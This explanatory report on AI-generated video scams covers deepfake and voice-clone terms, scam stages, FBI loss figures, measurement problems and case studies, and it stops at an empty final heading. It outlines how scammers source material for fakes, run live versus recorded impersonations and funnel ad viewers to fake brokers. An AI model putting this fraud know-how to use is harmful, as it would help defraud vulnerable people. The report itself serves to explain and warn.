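# AI-generated video scams and why people fall for them

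## What is an AI-generated video scam?

An AI-generated video scam is a fraud in which criminals use video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to get money from someone. They also use fake photographs and imitated voices, often alongside the video. A victim might see an advertisement in which a prime minister appears to recommend an investment, or talk on a video call to an attractive stranger whose face belongs to no real person.

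Scam victims send the money themselves, unlike victims of plain theft. In *ScamGPT*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, Swartz, Marwick and Larson (2025) define a scam as deceiving a person into "willingly sending money or sharing personal information". They treat AI mainly as a way to run old frauds faster, more cheaply and in more languages. They also note that the press prefers the rare case that costs one company millions, although smaller, more mundane frauds reach far more people.

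### The terms, and how each kind of fake is made

Synthetic media are video, images or sound that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. The word probably comes from the Reddit user "deepfakes", who shared face-swapped videos in 2017 (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*).

European Union law uses the word "deepfake" more broadly. The EU's AI Act refers to content that resembles "existing" persons, objects, places or events, and the European Commission (2026), in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, interprets "existing" to cover anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic video of an invented person is therefore a deep fake in EU law, but in the narrower sense it is synthetic media and not a deepfake. When the person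 is invented, nobody can come forward to say that the video shows them saying things they never said.

A face swap replaces one person's face with another's, in a recording or during a live call. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, a technical review (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026), describes the usual procedure. Software finds the face in each frame and aligns it. A model trained on many pictures of the replacement face then draws that face in the same pose and light as the original, and a final step blends the edges and matches the colours. Each frame must also be consistent with the ones before and after it, which is hard to achieve.

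Many fakes keep the original face. Lip-sync software alters only the area around the mouth to match a new soundtrack. Swartz and colleagues describe a set of 2023 advertisements whose makers dubbed an imitation of Elon Musk's voice over real footage of him from podcasts and conferences. Text-to-video models instead generate a whole scene from a written description. Many are trained on real footage that is gradually turned into random noise, and they learn to reverse the process until they can produce clean video from noise alone.

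A voice clone is AI-generated speech that imitates a particular person's voice. A model learns the distinctive features of the voice from recordings, then either reads typed text aloud in that voice or converts someone else's speech into it. According to Swartz and colleagues, a passable copy requires a few minutes of audio.

### The five steps of a scam

Scams differ much more in their stories than in their order of events. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors whom criminal syndicates had forced to work there. They study romance baiting, in which a scammer builds a relationship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. The more common name is pig-butchering fraud, which they avoid because they consider it dehumanising. They divide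 the scam into three stages, called the hook, the line and the sinker. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025), which simulates fraud on social platforms, uses almost the same stages but calls them initial contact, trust building and payment request. Swartz and colleagues add an exit stage.

Combining these accounts gives five steps. First, the scammer makes contact, often through a lure that reaches many people at once. Second, the target comes to believe that the person or the offer is genuine. Third, the scammer asks for money. Fourth, the target pays. Fifth, the scammer either asks again or disappears. The request and the payment are separate steps because a person can believe the whole story and still refuse to pay.

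Job scams fit the pattern too, as *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams that arrive by text message, makes clear. Set side by side, three frauds with little in common on the surface look like this:

| Step | Celebrity investment advert | Romance baiting | Job scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | A deepfake of Elon Musk on Facebook promotes a trading platform | A "wrong number" text or a dating profile | An unsolicited message offers $250–$500 a day for light remote work |
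| Belief | One video imitates a newscast; a website leads to apparent "brokers" | Weeks or months of personal messages, with a rare video call | A "recruiter", a "trainer" and 20–40 small tasks that seem to earn money |
| Request | The "brokers" urge the target to invest | The new friend introduces an investment platform | Scammers demand a minimum balance before any withdrawal |
| Payment | The victim pays in and sees a false balance | The victim pays in a little, often gets some back, then pays in far more | The victim deposits cryptocurrency |
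| Afterwards | Withdrawals fail | Invented fees and account freezes bring new demands | The victim loses access to everything |
| Source | Swartz and colleagues | Gressel and colleagues | *Anansi* |

Scammers usually use fake video to make contact with victims and gain their belief. The FBI's public warning *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) lists promotional clips for fake investments and private videos that "prove" an online contact is a real person. Video plays an even smaller part in romance baiting, where nearly all the work is typed conversation. Gressel and colleagues found face-faking tools in only some operations, for the occasional video call that a victim insists on or expects. By the time the victim sends large sums, a senior operator has taken over and persuades them mostly with a fake trading account that shows large profits.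 The job scam in the table uses no video.

In some scams, however, the scammer makes the request through the fake itself. The FBI describes scammers posing as company executives and police officers in real-time video chats. A scammer who phones in a relative's cloned voice can make contact, convince the victim and make the request within a few minutes. In cases like these, the fake has to stay convincing while the victim decides whether to pay, unlike a celebrity advertisement seen weeks earlier.

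In the last step, scammers target earlier victims again. In July 2026 the FBI warned of criminals who offer to recover victims' losses. One of their lures was a deepfake of a senior FBI leader, who urged viewers to file a complaint on a website that imitated the bureau's own. The form asked for little more than contact details, the type of scam and the amount lost, so anyone who filled it in told the scammers that they had paid before and how much.

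### Four uses of a fake

Sorting the fakes by whom or what they show is useful because the viewer has something different to compare each kind with.

Some AI-generated video scams show a celebrity, an official or an expert. *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam* (Foran, 2026) describes a cryptocurrency fraud that used a deepfake of Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister. Viewers know such a face well, but they have only seen it on a screen, as they do in the scam.

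Others show an invented stranger. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues about playing a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, which the operation chose because most men would not ask about the details. The target has no real woman to compare the fake with, so it only has to look like a person.

Someone the victim knows is harder to impersonate, because the victim can compare the fake with years of memories and can often expose it by calling the real person. The FBI gives the example of a scammer who uses a short clip in a loved one's voice to plead for money in an emergency. The scammer relies on alarm and haste to keep the victim from checking with the real person first.

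Finally, some scams show an event or a product that does not exist. According to the FBI, for example, criminals use AI-generated pictures of natural disasters to collect donations for fraudulent charities. Viewers may not think to doubt the picture, because they are focused on the cause or the bargain and the scam does not depend on their recognising a particular person.

### Realism, detectability and payment

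Discussions of deepfakes often conflate three questions: how closely the fake resembles genuine footage (realism), how reliably a person or program can tell it is fake (detectability), and whether the target pays. The answer to one does not necessarily determine the answers to the others.

How realistic a fake video looks to people is different from how easily software can detect it. Gazis and colleagues explain that the final blending and colour-matching can remove every flaw a viewer would notice while leaving odd compression patterns that software can pick up. Ho and colleagues note that many detectors depend on faint traces that social-media compression, screen recording or video-call software can wipe out. A fake that has passed through all of these is harder for a program to catch, though it looks no more lifelike and may well look worse.

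Detecting a fake does not always prevent payment. Ho and colleagues argue that even a perfect detector would not guarantee prevention, since the warning may arrive after the transfer or the recipient may ignore it. Some victims of romance scams keep sending money after friends or their bank have warned them, according to Swartz and colleagues. People can also escape a scam without detecting anything wrong in the video or sound. When someone impersonated a Ferrari executive, the recipient ended the attempt by asking a question that only the real executive could have answered.

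The European Commission similarly distinguishes realism from deception. It considers a photorealistic video more likely to count as a deep fake, but the classification also depends on whether the video could mislead its likely audience in the setting where they will see it. The Commission gives particular consideration to children, the elderly and people who know little about AI. The same video can therefore count as a deep fake for one audience but not for another.

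### Two views of what decides the outcome

One view is that whether someone loses money to a video scam depends more on their vulnerability than on how realistic or detectable the fake is. Vulnerability means the lasting traits and temporary circumstances that make a person more likely to believe a scammer and pay. Swartz and colleagues give the examples of travelling, which lasts days, and insecure work, which may last years.

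The way scammers choose their targets lends this some support. The operators whom Gressel and colleagues studied ask new contacts about their job, family and investment experience, and drop those who seem too poor or too hard to manipulate. They prefer lonely targets. If a good enough fake could persuade anyone, scammers would have less reason to be so selective. But much of this screening takes place before any video call, so it reveals little about what a convincing face adds later.

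In *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, Ashraf (2026) makes a related argument from a practitioner's standpoint: the real target of an attack is the victim's decision, so the fake only needs to be plausible to someone who is frightened or in a hurry. The argument differs slightly in that Ashraf does not assume the victim is naive, because the scammer largely creates the urgency and secrecy that cloud the decision. The paper proposes a model whose hypotheses have yet to be tested, and the only incident it works through is a corporate fraud.

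The opposing view is that realistic fakes have removed a protection people used to rely on. Until recently, a scammer using a stolen photograph had to avoid video calls, and the excuses were a warning sign. St. Clair (2026) observes in *Don't be fooled by scammer deepfakes* that live face-faking has removed that sign. The FBI makes the same point about the clumsy spelling and grammar that once marked fraudulent messages. If asking for a video call was a sensible precaution, then good fakes newly expose careful people, and calling them vulnerable does not explain why they are fooled.

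*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) supports this view with three thefts in which victims trusted forged voices or faces. All three victims were handling business payments, however, so the findings may not apply to a pensioner on Facebook. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers showed people deepfake clips as if they were genuine and recorded their brain activity and eye movements. Neither the participants' conscious judgement nor these physical measures revealed the fakes. The researchers conclude that protection must come from automated detection and from labels that record where a video originated. But the experiment tested only whether people believed a clip was real, so it doesn't show whether they would go on to pay a scammer.

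The romance-baiting study is stronger evidence against the vulnerability claim. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with two partners, both supposedly human. One was a large language model, a program that writes text. The volunteers complied with 46% of the program's requests and 18% of the human operator's. Because the same people dealt with both partners, the gap must come from the performance rather than their vulnerability. The study was small, used typed messages and put no one's savings at stake, but it shows that the quality of a deception can matter a good deal.

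If people fall for these scams mostly because they are vulnerable, scammers should keep making money from crude fakes, and warnings that a video is AI-generated should protect few of the people inclined to believe it. If people fall for them mostly because the videos look real, better fakes should fool people who would have rejected worse ones, and reliable detectors should reduce losses.

Anyone who pays a scammer can be called vulnerable afterwards, which makes the claim that victims are vulnerable true by definition. Testing the claim requires signs of vulnerability from before the payment, such as isolation, debt or an earlier loss to fraud, and a comparison with people who saw the same fake video and didn't pay.

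## How much money is lost, and how much of it involves AI?

People who complained to the FBI about internet crime in 2025 reported losing $20.9 billion. Complaints that mention AI account for about 4% of that sum. Both figures come from the *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which the FBI published in April 2026. IC3 is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, and losses were 26% higher than in 2024. Its annual report included a section on AI for the first time. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints that contained AI-related information, with losses of $893.3 million. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. The FBI did not track AI references in earlier years, so its figures cannot show whether the share is rising.

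### Which frauds the AI-linked losses came from

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-linked losses, or 71%. No other category exceeds $31 million. The table covers six kinds of fraud, with shares and averages calculated from the FBI's totals. In business email compromise, criminals trick a company's staff into sending them money, so the victims are mostly firms.

| Type of fraud | All losses | AI-linked losses | AI-linked share | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI-linked complaints |
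|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Tech support | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Romance and other false relationships | $929m | $19m | 2.0% | $40,100 | $30,400 |
| Government impersonation | $798m | $7m | 0.9% | $24,600 | $27,200 |
| Employment | $363m | $13m | 3.5% | $14,700 | $18,200 |

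The average AI-linked complaint involves a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Much of that gap arises because investment fraud makes up about a fifth of AI-linked complaints but only 7% of complaints overall. Investment fraud victims who mentioned AI lost more than the average investment fraud victim, while romance and tech support fraud victims who mentioned it lost less than the average for their type of fraud.

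These averages are weak evidence of whether AI makes every kind of fraud more persuasive, though one might expect larger losses in every row if it did. People who lose a lot of money may write longer complaints, with more chances to mention AI, and a few huge losses can distort the average for the 135 AI-linked complaints about business email.

The FBI's tables by crime type account for 13,496 AI-linked complaints and about $799 million in losses. Nearly 8,900 other AI-linked complaints and $95 million in losses have no category, so the true shares for some kinds of fraud may be a little higher.

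### What the AI label covers

The FBI classifies a complaint as "AI related" if the information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence. This requires no evidence that the criminals used AI or that AI made the victim pay. A complaint about a fake investment platform that promises profits from an "AI trading" program would therefore qualify, even if a person typed every message and the program never existed. The FBI doesn't count these complaints separately, but they could inflate the total considerably because investment fraud accounts for most of the AI-linked losses.

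Some official summaries omit this distinction. The US Senate Aging Committee (2026) describes the $893 million as "tied to AI-enabled scams", a stronger claim than the FBI's definition supports.

The total also covers more than video scams. It includes cloned voices, invented profiles and messages written by chat programs, as well as 1,764 complaints of extortion and 763 of harassment or stalking, crimes that don't necessarily involve deceiving the victim. In investment fraud, according to the FBI, scammers often use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each recipient.

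The FBI's closest figure for AI video scams covers investment clubs, online groups in which supposed insiders give trading tips. The FBI says these clubs use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and company heads. About 1,600 people complained about them in 2025 and reported losing $160 million. That total includes losses to clubs that used no AI-generated media and excludes losses to other kinds of fraud that did use it.

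Reported losses to voice-cloning scams are small, despite heavy press coverage. The FBI puts losses to distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million, and does not state that every caller used a voice clone. Americans reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025. *Robocalls* (2026), a study of unwanted phone calls, cites this figure from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FBI and FTC collect their reports separately, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

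Even when a complaint describes a fake video, the video may not have caused the loss. Romance-baiting victims, for example, send the largest sums after seeing false profits in a trading account. If a victim reports both the fake video and the false profits, the whole loss counts toward the AI-linked total.

### How much goes unreported

The FBI total also misses a lot of fraud. Many victims cannot know that a program wrote the messages they received or drew the face in a profile picture. Investment victims lost $8.6 billion, while AI-linked investment complaints came to $632 million, and the FBI concludes from this gap that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap would look the same if most investment scammers had used no AI. The AI-linked share of investment losses could be anywhere from well under 7%, if many complaints merely mention AI, to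 most of the total.

Most victims never complain to an authority. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites FTC research finding that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. *The Trajectory of Romance Scams in the U.S* (2024) cites an FTC estimate that between 2% and 6.7% of fraud against older victims is reported.

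A reporting rate of 4.8% implies about 20 victims for every complaint. Mengesha and colleagues apply that multiplier to complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud, which includes most pig-butchering fraud, and estimate about 1.24 million American victims in 2025. They add that nobody can tell how many of those complaints involved a deepfake.

Multiplying the $893 million by 20 in the same way would be a mistake. The surveys behind the 4.8% date from 2005 to 2017, and someone who has lost their savings is probably more likely to go to the FBI than someone who has lost $50. If so, the missing complaints are mostly about smaller sums. Some double counting also pushes the totals up. The FBI notes that its $1.4 billion figure for recovery scams, which target people who have already lost money, may include what those people lost the first time.

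Under-reporting affects the total losses more than the share involving AI. If victims of AI-assisted fraud complain as often as other victims, 4% is still a fair estimate of the share of losses whose victims would mention AI, however large the real total is. But when victims don't notice that AI was used, the reported share is too low.

### A twentyfold rise in reports

The FBI has only one year of data on AI, so evidence of a trend has to come from other sources. In December 2025, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab published an analysis of 531,000 fraud reports. Some came from a helpline run by AARP, an American organisation for older people. The rest came from Scam Tracker, the Better Business Bureau's (BBB) public database of scams reported in the United States and Canada. The BBB is a private network that handles complaints about businesses. According to AARP's *AI Makes It Next to Impossible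 to Detect Scams. Now What?*, the number of scams that victims identified as AI-enabled rose 20-fold from 2023 to 2025.

AARP says reports rose twentyfold but doesn't say how many there were. The increase could be from 10 to 200 or from 1,000 to 20,000, which would call for very different responses.

The analysis also depends on what victims noticed and chose to mention. Lisa Reppell, one of its authors, observes that the rise coincides with the arrival of AI, but it also coincides with the spread of words for describing AI fakes. Few people in early 2023 would have called a suspicious advertisement a deepfake, but by 2025 nearly nine in ten older Americans in a University of Michigan poll said they worried about AI-enabled scams. A victim who reported "a fake video of a celebrity" in 2023 might have called the same video AI two years later.

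The BBB Institute's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious about the same database. Its researchers searched the written reports for AI-related keywords and found a notable increase, which they attribute to more AI scams, greater public awareness or both. They warn that the search also picks up robocalls, ordinary chatbots and other automated systems, and misses scams whose victims never suspected AI. Some of the reports described fake jobs training AI systems, in which AI was part of the scammer's story, as it would be in a fake "AI trading" offer.

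Nobody has yet worked out how much of the rise comes from greater awareness of AI. One way to find out would be to count reports by what they describe, whether or not they mention "AI". If reports of online videos in which celebrities recommend investments also rose 20-fold, a change in vocabulary could not explain that increase.

Other Scam Tracker figures show little sign that scams in general have become more effective. The share of reports that included a loss fell from 44.4% in 2024 to 39.8% in 2025, and the median loss among those who lost money fell from $130 to $93. But the mix of scams also changed, with text messages rising from under 10% of reports to almost 15%, so these declines do not prove that AI-assisted scams became less effective.

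The Microsoft analysis also shows that few of the scams reported to AARP's helpline in 2025 involved family impersonation. Impostor schemes made up half of all the reports. The scammer posed as a business or an official in about 20,400 of those schemes, and as a member of the victim's family in only about 700.

Canadians filed 3,201 of the 2025 Scam Tracker reports. Nearly 65% included a loss, and the median loss was 151 Canadian dollars, far less than the $900,000 the Ontario senior lost to the Mark Carney deepfake scam. For investment scams, the median was 4,354 Canadian dollars. A private body collected these reports from a small, self-selected group and didn't count AI scams separately, so the figures can't be used to check whether the FBI's 4% holds in Canada.

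### Exposure and harm per exposure

If the number of victims of deepfake investment scams doubles in a year, scammers may have reached twice as many people with equally persuasive videos, or the same number of people with videos that are twice as effective. The difference bears on the claim that viewers' vulnerability matters more than the videos' realism. If realism decides the outcome, a larger share of viewers should pay as the fakes improve, other things being equal.

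Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for telling these cases apart. They argue that a raw count of incidents combines people's willingness to report, the number of people exposed to the risk, and how often exposure leads to harm. An analyst writes a precise question, then estimates the number of harmful events and opportunities for harm in two periods. Dividing the growth in harm by the growth in exposure gives the change in harm per exposure.

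The paper uses self-driving cars as an example. US regulators recorded 537 crashes that met the definition in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, a 1.9-fold rise. Over the same period, the cars' estimated mileage grew 3.3-fold, from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The paper calls this pattern "mitigating" because exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls. The pattern is "escalating" when both rise, "concentrating" when fewer people are exposed but each exposure does more harm, and "receding" when both fall. A case is "unclassifiable" if the estimates are too poor to choose between these patterns.

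Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many US residents exposed to online investment scams with AI-generated media lose money each year. They first searched a public database of AI incidents built from news stories and found 13 matching entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025. The 2025 entries could represent between 23 and 970,166 victims, because some describe one person and others a whole campaign. They then used the FBI's figures for all investment fraud. Complaints rose by a factor of 1.5, from about 48,000 to 73,000, and losses rose by a factor of 1.3. Most of those complaints do not mention AI, so the researchers had low confidence in their conclusion that harm had probably increased.

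Exposure proved harder to estimate because it requires counting every scam advertisement, message and call that reached someone, including those that failed. Complaint databases omit people who scroll past a fake advertisement without reporting it. BBB Institute publishes a figure called "exposure", but it is the proportion of all reports that concern a particular scam.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore treat the case as unclassifiable. They guess that exposure is growing faster than harm, which would suggest that people are learning to recognise the scams. Even if they are right about the growth, there are other explanations. For example, scammers might be showing the same people the same advertisement more often, which would lower the harm per exposure even if no one had become better at recognising scams.

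### Why vendors' percentages do not help

Lacking better data, Mengesha and colleagues looked at cybersecurity industry figures, though they consider them not directly relevant. These include a fourfold increase in deepfakes detected worldwide between 2023 and 2024, and a 1,300% increase in deepfake fraud attempts against contact centres from 2024 to 2025.

The same complaints can support the conclusion that deepfake scams are becoming much more effective or much less effective, depending on which exposure figure we use. This calculation treats the 1.5-fold rise in investment complaints as the growth in harm. If exposure means the number of American adults online, which has barely changed, harm per exposure rose by half. If exposure grew fourfold, harm per exposure fell by more than 60%. If exposure grew 14-fold, which is what a 1,300% increase means, harm per exposure fell by nearly 90%.

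None of these percentages measures what is required for the calculation, and none shows whether anyone lost money. Attacks on company contact centres reveal little about the scams pensioners see on Facebook. A vendor may detect more deepfakes because it has signed up more customers or improved its software. A percentage increase given without a starting number may represent only a handful of cases, and firms that sell protection against deepfakes have an interest in reporting large increases.

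Dollar figures from companies can mislead in a similar way. Microsoft announced that it had thwarted $4 billion in fraud attempts between April 2024 and April 2025. The sum covers fraud of every kind, but it appears just above a passage on AI-enhanced scams, so a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of AI fraud. It also represents thwarted attempts rather than losses.

Social media companies have much better data on exposure because they know how often each advertisement appeared and to how many people. AARP reports that in October 2025 the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project found that Meta had taken $49 million from scammers for Facebook and Instagram advertisements that used deepfakes of politicians and other public figures. If platforms released yearly viewing figures for advertisements they had removed as scams, researchers could compare the figures with complaints that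 name the same advertisements and begin to estimate how many viewers go on to pay.

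## How are the fakes made, delivered and used?

A scammer who wants to fake a celebrity recommending an investment can use the hours of interviews and speeches available online. Most private people have much less online, perhaps some photographs and a short clip with sound, but that is enough for several kinds of fake.

### What the maker needs

*What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) lists the source material for the first three kinds of fake in the table, as background to an experiment on spotting deepfakes. The other two appear in *Deepfakes Seek Deep Pockets* (2026) by Graphika, a firm that investigates coordinated activity on social media. Graphika identified more than 50 cases of AI-assisted financial fraud on YouTube, TikTok and Facebook in March 2026.

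| Kind of fake | Source material | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Voice clone | A short recording of the person speaking | Phone calls in someone else's voice |
| Face swap | One photograph of the person | False identities, including in live calls |
| Lip-sync | Minutes of video of that person talking | Celebrity advertisements with a new soundtrack |
| Animated photograph | Public photographs of the person | Videos of the musician Jaden Smith offering money |
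| Invented person | No recording of a real individual | "Single" women soldiers on Facebook |

Estimates of how much speech is needed to clone a voice have fallen sharply. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, head of the security firm Pindrop, told AARP that it took 20 hours of recordings eight years earlier. He says three seconds of speech and a LinkedIn photograph are now enough to make a talking deepfake. Pindrop sells protection against fraud, so the three-second figure deserves some caution. Swartz and colleagues estimate that a passable voice clone takes a few minutes of speech. Many people have posted enough video to meet either estimate.

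The fakes that reach the public are the best of a larger batch. Pasternak and colleagues generated over 1,000 manipulated clips with freely available software. They threw out clips that flickered, had visible edges around the face or showed lips out of sync with the sound, and used 150 in their experiment. A scammer making an advertisement can do the same, so it hardly matters if most attempts fail.

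The fall in cost since 2024 is visible in what scammers produce. Graphika found 27 Spanish-language TikTok accounts that all used fake videos of Jaden Smith, some with a bank pasted in behind him to suggest he had been there. Making these videos required no actor or film crew. Ordinary advertising software now automates some of the work too. When the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz bought test advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in November 2025, Meta's system offered him ten AI-generated variants, with new slogans and invented people of different ethnicities. His account is included in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

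Some commercial services make customers prove that a voice is theirs before the service will produce a high-quality clone, and they keep records that could identify an abuser. Scammers can avoid both safeguards by running free software on their own computers.

### Recorded and live fakes

In a live face swap, a person is talking behind the borrowed face and can answer questions, which a recorded fake can't do. But the scammer can't choose the best take, and the software has to produce the fake in real time. A live call also occupies an operator from start to finish, whereas a recorded advertisement can play to thousands of people at once. Recordings are therefore better suited to finding strangers, and live calls to convincing someone who is already in conversation.

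Recorded and live fakes can rely on the same technology. The face-swap model that Pasternak and colleagues used for their recorded clips is also the basis of a live package that its sellers market for fraud.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm involving AI. Its *AI Deepfake Scam Impersonates Dubai Prince, Defrauds Victims* (2026) describes fraudsters who appeared on live video calls as Dubai's crown prince and drew victims into online romances. Its *Deepfake Scam Calls Impersonate Finnish Police Officers* (2026) describes callers on Google Meet who posed as well-known officers and persuaded victims to reveal their banking credentials. The callers targeted foreign residents in particular, who may know less about how the Finnish police normally contact people.

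AI writes the monitor's summaries, so they are weak evidence on technical details. A scammer could also play a recorded clip into a call and blame a bad connection when the face doesn't respond. A victim describing the call later might not know whether the fake was generated live or recorded.

### From advertisement to blocked withdrawal

The celebrity investment scam is older than deepfake video. Nordea, a Nordic bank, describes advertisements that put a famous person's name and photograph beside a headline about an investment that "baffles experts" and linked to what looked like a newspaper article. Scammers have since replaced the photograph with a fake video endorsement, often in the style of a news report, so that viewers trust the programme as well as the person. *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Scam Leads to €33,000 Loss in Bulgaria* (OECD, 2026) describes a 62-year-old victim who saw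 such a report with the faces and voices of several public figures.

The scammer pays a platform to show the video as an advertisement. Graphika traced a YouTube campaign in which India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, seemed to promise viewers 85,000 rupees (about $920) within 24 hours. The advertisements displayed the logos of large banks and led to five websites, four of them at addresses registered between January and March 2026. Because new addresses are quick to set up, taking one down does little to stop a campaign.

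One of the sites used the branding of a real Indian brokerage and invited visitors to sign up for free, probably to collect their personal or financial details. Contact forms also help scammers identify who is interested. Thousands of people may watch the video and do nothing, but the few who leave a phone number give the scammer a way to reach them.

Next, a "broker" calls. According to *How it happens*, by Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, fraudsters may call several times a day, or less often while staying in touch for years. They start with one investment and follow it with others.

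The victim's money goes to the scammers but seems to arrive in a trading account. According to GRIP's *Sweden sees surge in fraudulent trading platforms*, the Swedish regulator has warned consumers about 104 platforms that imitate real ones, with charts, dashboards and testimonials. Scammers control the balance on the screen, so they can make the investment appear to grow as fast as they like.

The deception usually lasts until the victim tries to take money out. The scammers then refuse the withdrawal, demand a fee first or stop answering. Some come back later with a recovery scam.

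A network in Georgia, in the Caucasus, took $35 million from savers with deepfake advertisements and invented news reports. The OECD's *Georgia-Based AI Deepfake Scam Defrauds €33 Million* (2025) calls the fake endorsements "pivotal" in deceiving the victims. The endorsements probably drew in many victims, but scammers ran the same kind of advertisement with still photographs before they had deepfakes. Measuring how much the video added would require comparing how many people sign up, and later pay, after each kind of advertisement.

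### What happened in Sweden

In the best-known Swedish case, scammers impersonated the financial journalist Gabriel Mellqvist and the investor Günter Mårder in advertisements on Meta's platforms. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1256*, an entry in a public collection of reports about AI-related harm, describes the advertisements as "purportedly" AI-generated and says they cost at least 5,000 Swedes around 500 million kronor ($52.5 million) in 2025. Sveriges Radio's *Thousands of small savers in Sweden conned out of millions* (2025) gives the same figures, and Omni's *Savers are being deceived* (2025) attributes them to Finansinspektionen.

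The regulator's annual consumer report, Finansinspektionen's *Konsumentskyddsrapport 2026* (2026), estimates that about 5,000 people lost over 500 million kronor in 2025, an average of at least 100,000 kronor (about $10,500) each. The scam was a "pump and dump", in which criminals buy shares in a small company, push up the price with misleading tips and then sell. The victims bought real shares rather than sending money to a fake broker.

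According to the regulator, scammers advertised on social media through fake accounts in the names of Swedish finance personalities and directed anyone who replied to closed chat groups. The first tips won the members' trust by making small profits on real shares, which members could check in their own brokerage accounts. The scammers then gave a "hot" tip about a tiny company listed in the United States. As members bought its shares, the price jumped, and the scammers sold theirs. The price collapsed, leaving the members with shares worth far less than they had paid. The scammers didn't have to block withdrawals. Members were free to sell at any time, but after the collapse few people wanted to buy.

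The regulator doesn't mention AI when it describes the method. Its estimate covers everyone who lost money this way, whether they had seen a deepfake, a stolen photograph or no picture at all. Swedish journalists reported that scammers had used AI to imitate Mellqvist and Mårder, so deepfakes clearly played some part. The database's headline attributes the whole loss to deepfake advertisements, but nobody has counted how many of the 5,000 saw one.

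The number of victims is uncertain. Swedish police received about 3,900 reports of investment fraud of every kind in 2025, fewer than the regulator's estimate for pump-and-dump schemes alone. Under-reporting may explain the gap, especially since people who bought real shares through a real broker may think they made a bad investment.

In *Pump and dump scam nets Kiwi investors* (2025), New Zealand's Financial Markets Authority reports that the chat groups appear to have dozens of members, but most are automated accounts the scammers control. An "investment mentor" may start by recommending a well-known company, such as Nvidia or Tesla, and move on to the small company later. The scheme can take weeks or months. After the crash, the scammers often tell victims they are entitled to compensation, then ask for identity documents or an application fee.

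Fortune (2025) describes Instagram advertisements that used AI-generated videos of the American investment strategist Abby Joseph Cohen to lead viewers to fraudulent WhatsApp groups. In another case, the FBI seized $214 million from the promoters of a single Chinese stock scam, who found victims through Facebook and Instagram. Australia's securities regulator suspects that scammers deliberately target people close to retirement, who have savings and want to invest them, according to The New Daily's *Hijacked economist's impersonation scams warning* (2026).

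### Remedies, charities, shops and ransom demands

A fake video of a doctor can sell a product quickly. In September 2025 David Amron, a surgeon in Beverly Hills, watched a Facebook video in which he appeared to promote a $50 "miracle" cream. Amron treats lipedema, a painful and incurable condition in which fat builds up under the skin. He told AARP that some of his own patients had bought the cream. He thinks the criminals altered genuine videos of his work and animated a photograph of his institute's research director to make the director speak too. The video also showed Oprah Winfrey and the singer Kelly Clarkson. Amron posted warnings and appeared on national television, but it took months to get the video taken down.

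The case is better evidence than most celebrity scams that realism matters, because patients could compare the man on the screen with a doctor they knew. A crude imitation would probably have fooled fewer of them. But they were also in pain, had no cure and trusted him, and the cream cost only $50. The case doesn't show which of these factors mattered most.

Peter Smedman, a 79-year-old Swede with severe osteoarthritis, bought capsules after seeing a fake clip from a morning television programme. In it, a man who introduced himself as a familiar TV doctor said the capsules would make him completely healthy in a few weeks. Smedman thought the video seemed genuine and was glad of an easy solution. According to MTV Uutiset, he told reporters that the online shop seemed more credible when he saw that it accepted Klarna, a payment service he had used before.

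Fake charities can offer money as well as ask for it. The FBI has warned that scammers use fake disaster pictures to collect donations, but some of the accounts impersonating Jaden Smith claimed to represent a charitable foundation giving money away. They told customers of large American banks to contact them on WhatsApp, where Graphika expects the scammers to ask for account details. Smith is known for his charity work, which makes the offer more plausible. Graphika suggests that the Spanish soundtrack may reach people who have seen fewer warnings, since most are in English.

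Fake shops and products attract people mainly with bargains. AARP describes deepfakes that offered free merchandise but signed people up for expensive subscriptions without their noticing. Other fake shops work without deepfakes. The scams that Singapore police reported to Meta included offers of a designer brand at 80% off and tickets to concerts that did not exist.

In a fake kidnapping, the scammer sends a ransom demand with an altered photograph of a relative, who may appear tied up or injured. The original photograph can come from the relative's social media page. The scammer relies on alarm and haste, as in an emergency call with a cloned voice, so the photograph only has to look real at a glance. A face swap in a long romance scam has to be much better because it must stay convincing through many minutes of calm conversation.

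### How advertising finds the audience

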